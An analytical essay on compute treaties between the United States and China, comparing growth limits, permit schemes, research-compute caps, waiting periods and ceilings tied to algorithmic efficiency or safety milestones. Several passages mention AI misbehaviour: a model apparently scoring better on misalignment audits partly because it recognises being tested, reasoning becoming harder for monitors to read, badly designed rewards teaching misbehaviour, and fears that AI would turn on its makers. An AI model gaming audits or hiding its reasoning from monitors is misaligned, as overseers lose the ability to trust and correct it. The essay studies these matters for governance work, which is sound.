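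China would also get far more chips, both in absolute terms and relative to the United States. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the scenario's shares of world compute before the deal and in 2040. It also calculates from the scenario's supplement that the total grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the world starts with 100 units, those figures work out as follows:

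| | Share before the deal | Units | Share in 2040 | Units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 80 | 35% | 350,000 | 4,375-fold |
| China | 8% | 8 | 20% | 200,000 | 25,000-fold |
| Other countries | 12% | 12 | 45% | 450,000 | 37,500-fold |

Under Plan A, the American lead over China in chips would shrink from 10:1 to 1.75:1. The United States would keep adding chips throughout, within a yearly limit on growth, but China's stock would grow faster. On average, China's annual growth factor would have to be about 19% higher than the American one. American companies would, however, have to stop advancing their AI capabilities at the common ceiling while others reach it.

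China might have made part of this gain anyway. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share would reach about 15% by 2031, based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project itself. That forecast starts from 11%, measured in power, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8% in Plan A. But if China was going to reach 15% without a deal, an agreement that took it to 20% nine years later would be a smaller concession than the table suggests.

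China's relative gain in chips could also be reversed. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newer data centers, and the chips left in storage would be in about the old ratio of ten to one. This addresses the commitment problem, since China could not keep its larger share of chips after a breakdown. It would, however, keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought doubts that governments would destroy data centers their economies depended on. If they didn't, China would start the next race in a much stronger position than it has now, with an industrial base that could carry it past the United States.

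### Would Beijing want it?

Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race and would therefore gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040* makes a similar case: "The more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind" (quoted in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*). The critique replies that Beijing may not see itself as falling behind. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident government might not accept invasive inspections to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that AI could strengthen the Party's power at home whichever country leads.

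One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that their argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is reasonable, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time. China has the most to gain while it is far behind, which is when the United States gives up the most by letting it catch up. The two could still agree at that point if Washington came to fear the race itself. Kokotajlo thinks it should, because he believes AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. In the simplified Powell model, a belief like that makes d large enough for the leader to accept even a rapid loss of its advantage.

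Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle disputes once they had signed. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. According to the critique, governments would not make their economies so vulnerable to each other without a procedure for resolving such disagreements. The author who replied said the team had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal. Kokotajlo compares the relationship he has in mind to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War. But those governments had a common enemy, and their cooperation did not last long after the war.

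### Versions with fewer chips

Letting everyone build so many chips creates another danger. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a collapse in 2033 would bring an explosion 25 times as fast as in 2030. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and an explosion that would have lasted a year could be over in less than a day. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up on further research, similarly estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow the explosion about sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. At the low end, the acceleration by 2040 would be about 150-fold.

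Larsen, another of the plan's authors, therefore wants researchers to develop a version that limits compute more than algorithms, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. He lists several alternatives that might be as good as Plan A, including "GPU arms control", which would limit countries' stocks of AI chips or how many they add each year. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant estimated that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years.

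Forethought would first ban building new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too risky, the countries could allow more chips later, whereas governments that had already built huge stocks would be very reluctant to destroy them. But China would lose most of what Plan A offers it in hardware. If the ban began from the scenario's pre-deal shares, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China while the ban lasted, and Beijing would have to decide whether better access to algorithms made up for that.

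## Limits on growth instead of limits on totals

A growth-rate limit restricts how fast a country may add compute but sets no final total. Neither country would have to switch anything off, and both could keep building, which Forethought's building ban would prevent. Whether the limit would also let China catch up depends on how the treaty defines growth.

### Three rules for growth

Suppose again that the leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10. Negotiators could choose among three rules:

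- An equal percentage limit lets both countries multiply their compute by the same factor every year, for example by two.
- An equal yearly addition lets both add the same number of units every year, for example 20.
- Unequal rates let the trailing power grow faster, for example by tripling every year while the leader doubles.

If both countries build as much as the rule allows, their holdings develop like this:

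| Years from the start | Both double | Both add 20 | Leader doubles, trailing power triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 |
| 1 | 200 and 20 | 120 and 30 | 200 and 30 |
| 2 | 400 and 40 | 140 and 50 | 400 and 90 |
| 5 | 3,200 and 320 | 200 and 110 | 3,200 and 2,430 |
| Ratio after 5 years | 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gap after 5 years | 2,880 | 90 | 770 |

If the leader starts with 100 units of compute and the trailing power with 10, and both double each year, the ratio stays at ten to one for as long as the agreement lasts, while the gap grows from 90 units to 360 in two years. If both instead add 20 units each year, the ratio falls quickly but the gap stays at 90. After ten years the leader has 300 units and the trailing power has 210.

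The gap closes only if the trailing power is allowed to grow faster. With these numbers, parity comes after ln 10 ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) years, or about 5.7. The gap first gets much wider, peaking at about 860 units after four and a half years, so a Chinese government would have to trust throughout that time that it would later close. The faster rate also has to end at parity, or the trailing power would have one and a half times the leader's compute a year later. A treaty with unequal rates is therefore a form of phased convergence in which the leader's compute also keeps growing.

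The rules also differ in how much compute the leader gives up. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year without a limit, it would have about 9,800 units after five years. Equal doubling would leave it with a third of that, and equal additions of 20 units a year with 2%.

Equal additions look even harder to negotiate with real figures. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at 2.6-fold growth it would add about 22 million in 2026. If the treaty allowed each country to add 5 million a year, that would be less than a quarter of what American companies were on course to install, but two and a half times China's entire stock. The proposal in Continuations to limit additional gigawatts also uses equal additions, which work better for power because the two countries are closer on that measure.

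### Why anyone would accept a freeze of the ratio

An equal percentage limit on growth lets both countries' compute holdings grow but freezes the ratio between them. It therefore preserves the relative disadvantage that China would object to in an ordinary freeze. A trailing power might still prefer it.

The trailing power could keep building, and at one doubling a year it would pass 100 units, the leader's original level, after 3.3 years. A government that mainly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals might care more about that growth than about its rank. It would also avoid signing a treaty that set a permanent limit on its total compute, and it would gain time to improve its chips.

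The value of that time depends on whether countries can carry unused growth forward, a detail that negotiators could easily overlook. Suppose that China's compute grows only 1.5-fold a year for three years, from 10 units to about 34, and that its factories then start producing good chips in volume. If the rule lets a country double whatever it has, China may go to 68 units in the fourth year, and every slow year permanently lowers its limit. If unused growth carries forward, the limit doubles every year from the original 10 regardless of what China builds, and it may go to 160.

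A limit on the number of chips would reward better chips directly. A country that replaced its Ascend 910Cs with chips as fast as the B200 would more than triple its compute with the same number of chips. American chips would be improving too, so China would catch up only to the extent that its chips improved faster.

The leader has simpler reasons to accept a limit on growth. It keeps its relative advantage, its absolute lead keeps growing, and its companies keep buying chips. An American president could describe the deal as slowing the race while keeping the United States ahead.

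The limit preserves the ratio only if both countries reach it, though. If American compute doubled every year and China's grew only 1.4-fold a year, as Beijing's plan for 2030 implies, a ten-to-one American lead would become 42 to one after four years. China would be even worse off without an agreement, since the American total would then grow faster. But a rule that looks neutral would in practice restrain only the United States, and would not help China catch up.

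Like a freeze, a limit on growth would reward countries for overstating their compute in their opening declarations, but the reward would grow over time. If the limit allowed one doubling a year, each unit a country added to its declaration would raise its allowance by 32 units five years later.

### Churchill's naval holiday

Britain offered Germany an equal limit on growth before the First World War. The British navy was ahead in dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older ones obsolete, and both countries were starting more every year. On March 18, 1912, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, suggested to the House of Commons that both countries take a "holiday" from building in 1913. He expected Germany to start three large ships that year and Britain five in response, but if Germany started none, Britain would start none either. He estimated that Germany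 would save more than six million pounds.

The holiday was an equal growth limit set at zero for one year. In the same speech, Churchill said he wanted 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany, which would mean, for example, 16 British ships to 10 German ones. If both countries had then built as he expected, they would have had 21 and 13, a ratio of 1.62. A holiday would have kept the ratio at 1.6, so on numbers alone Germany had nothing to lose by accepting it.

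Germany refused anyway. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies, according to Churchill's memoir *The World Crisis*. That spring the German parliament added three battleships to the navy's program. Churchill repeated the idea in March 1913, and in Manchester that October he proposed that Britain put off four ships for twelve months if Germany put off two. German officials answered that a year without orders would idle the shipyards and put men out of work, and that the postponed ships would pile up the following year. Churchill had also left out any ships that Canada might pay for, so the offer looked less equal to the Germans.

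Yet Germany was by then willing to live with the British lead. In February 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the German building program, told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of about 16 to 10. The government was turning its attention to the army. But it would not sign an agreement to preserve the ratio, at least not in return for savings alone, which was all Churchill was offering. In talks a year earlier, Berlin had asked Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

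The episode is an imperfect test because a limit of zero lacks the main attraction of a growth limit, which is that the trailing power is allowed to keep building. Some Germans also suspected that Churchill was really addressing Liberals at home who disliked naval spending. But the complaint about shipyards applies more strongly to chips, because manufacturers learn to make advanced chips by making many of them. A Chinese factory that lost a year of orders would fall behind technically as well as in output. Allowing one doubling a year would avoid that problem, but it would not overcome the German reluctance to put an inferior position in writing. Beijing might likewise tolerate a seven-to-one ratio for years without ever agreeing to it.

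### How proposed limits compare with actual growth

Whether a growth limit restrains anyone depends on where negotiators set it and on what they measure:

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan for 2030 | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| A limit of one doubling | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| World AI compute, recent growth | 2.6-fold | 119-fold |
| A limit of two doublings | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |
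| World capacity for running AI agents, recent growth | 4.6-fold | 2,060-fold |

A limit of one doubling a year would leave the world's total compute after five years at about a quarter of what the recent trend would produce. A limit of two doublings a year would slightly slow growth in the capacity to run agents, but it would not affect growth in compute measured in H100-equivalents. If the treaty used H100-equivalents, the United States could accept the second limit as a symbolic concession.

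Plan A contains versions of both limits. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the countries in the scenario "effectively limit growth to about one doubling a year". He meant growth of the whole economy, which they restrain by capping compute and robots. The scenario's rule for the machines themselves, quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, lets production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year.

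The two figures are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. Forethought's figures for world compute in the scenario imply growth of 4.6-fold a year from 2030 to 2033 and 1.9-fold a year from then until 2040. So a limit of fourfold growth a year roughly matches the early years, and a limit of twofold growth roughly matches the later ones.

These limits are loose by ordinary standards. The scenario caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If that is the country's total, it allows compute to grow about 2.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, slightly slower than the recent world rate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cap is "not one of the core principles" of the plan. In the scenario, governments adopt it because they fear that faster economic growth would be destabilizing. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037 in the scenario.

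### Who gets the permits

Plan A enforces its growth limit through cap-and-trade, which several governments use for carbon emissions. Each country has a national cap, and companies need permits for the machines they install. Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

In 2032 the American cap on robots is 80 million, and *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the price of a permit at around $200,000. If the government sold all the permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay every American the scenario's $45,000 dividend. The reviewer thinks the permits would cost even more.

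For a latecomer, the first allocation of permits matters far more than the right to trade them. Suppose that the world starts with 110 units, 100 of them American and 10 Chinese, and that the countries allow it to double to 220 in the first year. They could divide the permits in several ways:

| Basis for dividing 220 permits | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 200 | 20 |
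| Equal shares | 110 | 110 |
| Population, at roughly four to one | 44 | 176 |

If permits are allocated by present holdings, China has to pay for every step toward parity while the United States gets its lead for free. To draw level that year, Chinese companies would have to buy 90 permits from American ones. Trading would allow this, unlike an ordinary percentage limit, and each permit sold would narrow the gap by two units because the seller loses what the buyer gains. But Washington could forbid the sales, as it now forbids the sale of its best chips. American companies could also outbid Chinese ones for China's own permits, which would widen the gap.

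Allocating permits by population would reverse the two countries' positions. The United States would have to buy 56 permits to keep running the machines it already had, while China could sell permits that its chip industry was too weak to use. No American government would agree to that unless it greatly feared the alternative. Equal shares are less extreme, but they would still let China grow 11-fold in a year when the United States could grow by only a tenth.

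Plan A favours China in compute, since China's share of the world total rises and its cap must therefore grow faster than the American one. In robots, however, China starts ahead. *Plan A by AI 2040* sees no obvious basis for dividing the robot caps and expects the United States to object to any that start from present holdings. Washington would then be opposing that starting point for robots while defending it for chips. This might help the negotiators, who could trade American room to grow in robots for Chinese room to grow in compute. The reviewer is more cautious, calling the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and preferring to leave it until a year or two after the main agreement.

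Permit trading could also help smaller users within a country. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes it for AI computation to reward efficiency, because the cost of compute has marginalized academics and small companies. A developer that needed less compute than its permits allowed could sell the unused permits. Chinese laboratories that had learned to work with few chips might also gain, but selling permits would leave them with less compute for running their models.

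### Limits on research compute

Governments could also let total compute grow freely and slow only the research that makes AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested requiring American companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else.

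In November, two members of the same team proposed a looser limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap "capabilities" research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. It defines this research broadly, as any work that improves what the models can do, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms, training, data preparation, and the internal use of AI for any of these. In the paper's example, a company without limits uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% for customers. With a 20% cap, research falls to 19% and customers get 51%.

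Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Growth in total compute may explain why the delay would not be longer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts a company's research compute to less than a quarter. But if the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after about a year and a half and keeps growing. Larsen and Dean call the delay most likely insufficient and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

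If the United States and China both adopted the 15% limit, it would at first act like an equal percentage limit. With their holdings at the end of 2025, the United States could use 2.1 million H100-equivalents for research and China 300,000, the same seven-to-one ratio as in total compute. That might still improve China's relative position. The American lead in training compute is wider, about 16 to one, which suggests that American companies use a much larger share of their compute for training than Chinese companies do. A common limit would therefore restrict American companies more. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the two ratios come from different sources and training is only part of research.

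Verification would be difficult even inside one country. The companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories with the help of AI, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for auditors to check. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the proposal's website, concedes that this basic procedure could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies could mislabel research or do it on outside machines. Dean and Larsen think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error for the United States would be 840,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times China's entire research allowance.

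### Waiting periods for AI that helps build AI

A waiting period limits the pace of AI development without counting research compute. After a company finishes training a new model, it must wait a set time before using that model to develop the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up work on its successor.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a speed limit among five principles for American law. Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive, has begun to apply a version to itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei recommends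 that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest.

A 14-day wait would add little delay at the present pace. If a company produces a new generation of models every six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and probably by less, since researchers can keep using the previous model. The rule would matter more if AI began improving itself quickly. A company whose AI could build a successor in a month would need at least six weeks per generation with a 14-day wait and four months with a 90-day one. However fast the AI became, a 14-day wait would limit companies to 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait to about four. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models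 that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would limit them to little more than one generation a year.

Waiting periods could help a trailing power if they apply only at the frontier. A Chinese developer half a year behind could use its newest model immediately, while an American one had to wait. This would in effect create unequal growth rates that end automatically when the follower catches up, and neither government would have to declare how many chips it has. With two generations a year and a 90-day wait for each, American companies could go without their newest models' help for up to six months a year, which is nearly as long as their estimated lead over Chinese developers.

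Lifland and colleagues think China would gain less than this suggests, because its companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy. If they are right, China would slow down along with the United States, and the lag would change little. Their argument is strongest while Chinese developers depend on distillation, and would no longer apply if those developers reached the frontier themselves. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with Beijing on safety without giving China room to grow. His approach would slow American research while export controls kept Chinese compute scarce.

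A waiting period also needs more inspection than its simplicity suggests. A company could break it by running the new model on unmonitored machines, so auditors would have to know how the company was using all of its compute (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to let the other's inspectors see how its laboratories use their chips from day to day, which is much more intrusive than counting the chips.

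## Ceilings that move with algorithmic efficiency or safety milestones

A fixed ceiling on compute restrains AI less every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a given level of capability takes half as much compute, so a country with 120 units can do what would have taken 240 when the treaty began. The parties could offset this with an indexed ceiling, which falls by a set rule as algorithms improve. They could also start with a low ceiling and raise it as safety research progresses.

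The rule for offsetting better algorithms is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ E(t)

where C(0) is the ceiling at the start and E(t) is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since then. If efficiency grows by a constant factor a each year, E(t) is a^t. A country at the ceiling then has fewer chips every year but roughly the same capability.

### How fast algorithms improve

The parties would need a figure for E. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, gives a much-cited estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI explains that any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell the best models apart, so the researchers combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models in one statistical model. It gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An AI model's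 expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as slope × (capability − difficulty) increases. The researchers then compared capability scores with training compute to separate the gains due to extra compute from those due to better software.

This method treats capability as a single number, and developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much lower figure by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their models used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what the largest models use. They also left out the later stages of training, where companies have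 made large gains. The true rate at the frontier is probably much closer to sixfold a year than to twofold.

The rate may also have risen since November 2025, when Ho and colleagues' data end. The best evidence is OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before further training teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Overall capability scores sped up much less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why. If a treaty assumed sixfold annual gains when the true rate was twelvefold, it would let effective compute double every year.

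In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's data by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also discusses training compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it.

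This weakens the case for prohibiting training runs above 10^27 operations, because that limit would not have restrained most of these models. It weakens the case for a stock cap less, because a stock cap also limits the compute available for experiments.

Laws in California and New York apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that American lawmakers lower this threshold to 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect his company more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These thresholds only determine which companies must follow safety rules, so lowering one doesn't require anyone to switch off chips.

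### Equality through the leader's cuts

Under a stock cap, somebody would. Suppose again that the leader has 100 units of compute, the trailing power has 10, and both grow 2.5-fold a year when they can. They agree on a ceiling of 120 that falls sixfold a year. The trailing power meets it when

10 × 2.5^t = 120 ÷ 6^t

which gives t = ln 12 ÷ ln 15, or about 0.9 years.

| Years from the start | Ceiling | Leader | Trailing power | Ratio |
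|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.07 | 106 | 106 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 49 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The leader hits the falling ceiling in under four weeks and has to take more than three quarters of its compute out of use over the next ten months. The leader's cuts close 77 units of the original 90-unit gap, while the trailing power's building closes only 13. Under a fixed ceiling, the trailing power would have built up to 120 units.

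After parity, both powers have to cut their compute. By the seventeenth month, the trailing power is back to the 10 units it started with, and it soon has to switch off chips it owned before the treaty. This resembles the low common limit that Japan wanted in 1934, except that this limit keeps falling. With actual holdings at the end of 2025 and a ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, the two countries would reach parity at 4.4 million after about ten months, by which time the United States would have taken more than two thirds of its chips out of use.

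China would gain more from this than its chip count suggests. If it could use algorithms as good as the American ones, its 23 units at parity would be as effective as 120 units at the start, a 12-fold increase in effective compute. But the Chinese government wants a chip industry, and it would have to tell its factories to stop expanding within a year.

The result also depends heavily on the disputed estimate of algorithmic progress:

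| Efficiency gain per year | Years to parity | Each side's holdings at parity | Years until the ceiling falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 120 | never |
| 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 23 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 20 | 1.1 |

A floor would reduce this effect. If the ceiling stopped falling at 50 units, which it would reach after about six months, the trailing power could keep building for another 15 months until it also had 50. The drawback is that AI systems would start becoming more capable again once the ceiling stopped falling.

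Cutting chips would slow the search for better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If a country's research compute fell from 100 units to 23 and its labor stayed the same, progress would run at about half its former speed, and sixfold annual gains would become about 2.5-fold. A ceiling indexed to measured gains would then fall more slowly, whereas one that kept assuming sixfold gains would force much deeper cuts than necessary.

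The index fits a per-run limit better, partly because the sixfold estimate concerns training and partly because companies could keep using their chips for other work. A limit of 10^26 operations would fall to 10^24 in about 2.6 years. But inspections would get harder, because smaller and smaller clusters could break the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If that cutoff fell at the same rate, it would reach a single H100 after a year and a half. No inspectorate could keep tracking ever smaller clusters for long, which helps explain why the draft also bans much of the research that improves algorithms.

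### Whose efficiency counts

The best training methods are company secrets, and the two countries have different ones. Suppose both countries start out equally efficient, and American methods then improve sixfold in a year while Chinese methods improve threefold. A common ceiling based on the American rate would fall from 120 units to 20. China would give up chips to offset algorithms it could not use, and its 20 units would do half as much as America's.

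Separate ceilings, each based on a country's own methods, would fix this by allowing China 40 units. But then a country would be allowed fewer chips whenever one of its developers made training more efficient, so both governments would have reason to understate their progress.

Inspectors could not easily find out the truth either. METR had broad access to Anthropic's information when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence could help other developers. METR was at least allowed to read it, but an American company would be far more reluctant to show such material to a Chinese inspector.

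The parties could base the index on published methods, which either side could test by repeating Patel and Han's experiment every year. Such an index would be hard to manipulate but would miss the secret advances that matter most at the frontier. Small experiments could also give misleading results because, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many methods help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A country that trains smaller models would then gain less from the same idea.

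Even with complete access, the answer would depend on the measure used. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, falling from 0.904 to 0.902, while the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 127 to 149. A ceiling tied to loss would have barely moved, while one tied to capability would have fallen. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI capability has units of constant size, so a one-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The parties would have to choose a measure and accept that it was partly arbitrary.

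### Who changes the number

Scher and colleagues would have people adjust the thresholds instead of using a formula. The thresholds in their draft agreement can change after it takes effect if its technical body proposes new figures and neither Washington nor Beijing vetoes them. The draft keeps the governing council small so that it can respond quickly.

The ceiling might have to fall as algorithms improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times what the draft allows. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, a model of that quality would fit under the limit after nine months. The draft's restrictions on algorithm research should slow this considerably, but they are harder to verify than a count of chips.

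If either government can veto changes, the old threshold stays in place until both agree to change it. A government that wanted more freedom to train could block each proposal and wait for more efficient algorithms to make the same amount of compute go further. If the ceiling instead fell automatically and either government could veto exceptions, it would keep falling unless both agreed to stop it. Neither would want to accept that without knowing how large the cuts could be. The governments could compromise by fixing a range in advance, for example between twofold and sixfold a year, and letting the technical body choose a figure within it based on the latest measurements.

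### Ceilings that rise when safety improves

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a safety milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

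Such a limit might take effect soon. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November, and the measure has been falling by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 two and a half months later and 0.68 four months later.

A compute treaty could work the same way, with a ceiling of 120 units that doubles each time researchers reach a milestone. If the parties also wanted to offset better algorithms, the full rule would be

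C(t) = C(0) × M(t) ÷ E(t)

where M(t) is the total increase that the milestones have earned. With sixfold efficiency gains, M would have to grow sixfold every year just to keep the number of chips constant.

Safety milestones can postpone parity even if the ceiling does not also move with algorithmic efficiency. Under a fixed ceiling of 120 units, the trailing power catches up after 2.7 years. If researchers reach a milestone after one year, when the leader has 120 units and the trailing power has 25, the ceiling doubles to 240, the leader starts building again, and parity comes after about 3.5 years. If the ceiling doubled every year, parity would take about eight years, and a trailing power growing 1.5-fold a year would never catch up. Although the rule is the same for both, the leader benefits first from every increase because it is already at the ceiling.

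An increase that applied only to the country that met the milestone could help the leader even more. The leader has more compute for safety experiments and direct access to the strongest models, but it would not necessarily meet the milestone first. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their pretraining improves, and that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. A Chinese laboratory with a weaker model might therefore pass a monitoring test that an American one failed. To prevent this, the treaty could require a monitoring method that works on models of a stated capability, though only a country with such models could then prove that its method worked on them.

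The parties could let the trailing power catch up by raising the ceiling only after that country had reached it and both had met the safety milestone. The leader would then have a reason to share its safety methods, because its rival's failure to meet the milestone would hold it back too. But Beijing could build slowly to keep the United States at the lower ceiling for longer.

### Testing and certifying a milestone

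Researchers don't yet have a safety test reliable enough to decide when a compute ceiling should rise. Anthropic's automated audits, for example, score models for misaligned behavior (lower is better). Its small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, and its much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score. If the milestone were a score below 2.5, a developer might reach it by training a model that was better at spotting audits.

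Perplexity is also a flawed limit because, as Kaplan points out, it misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the capability index, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that companies would respond by using more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

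Developers could also deliberately make their models' perplexity look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve.

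Its objection about unused progress applies to compute ceilings too, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the ceiling held. If efficiency rose 36-fold while the ceiling stayed at 120 for two years, and the ceiling then doubled, the leader could soon have 72 times the effective compute it started with. Smaller, more frequent increases would reduce the jump at each milestone, but not the efficiency gains between them.

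Somebody also has to decide whether a milestone has been met, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have. The evaluators would check safety practices and track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and what the compute is used for. A treaty could turn the measure of oversight into a milestone, for example by requiring that people be able to stop any agent doing AI research.

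In an agreement between governments, each possible certifier has a weakness. National regulators would be tempted to pass their own companies. A joint body would need access to the secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If it decided by consensus, the country with less to gain from a higher ceiling could refuse to certify anything.

### How Plan A raises its ceiling

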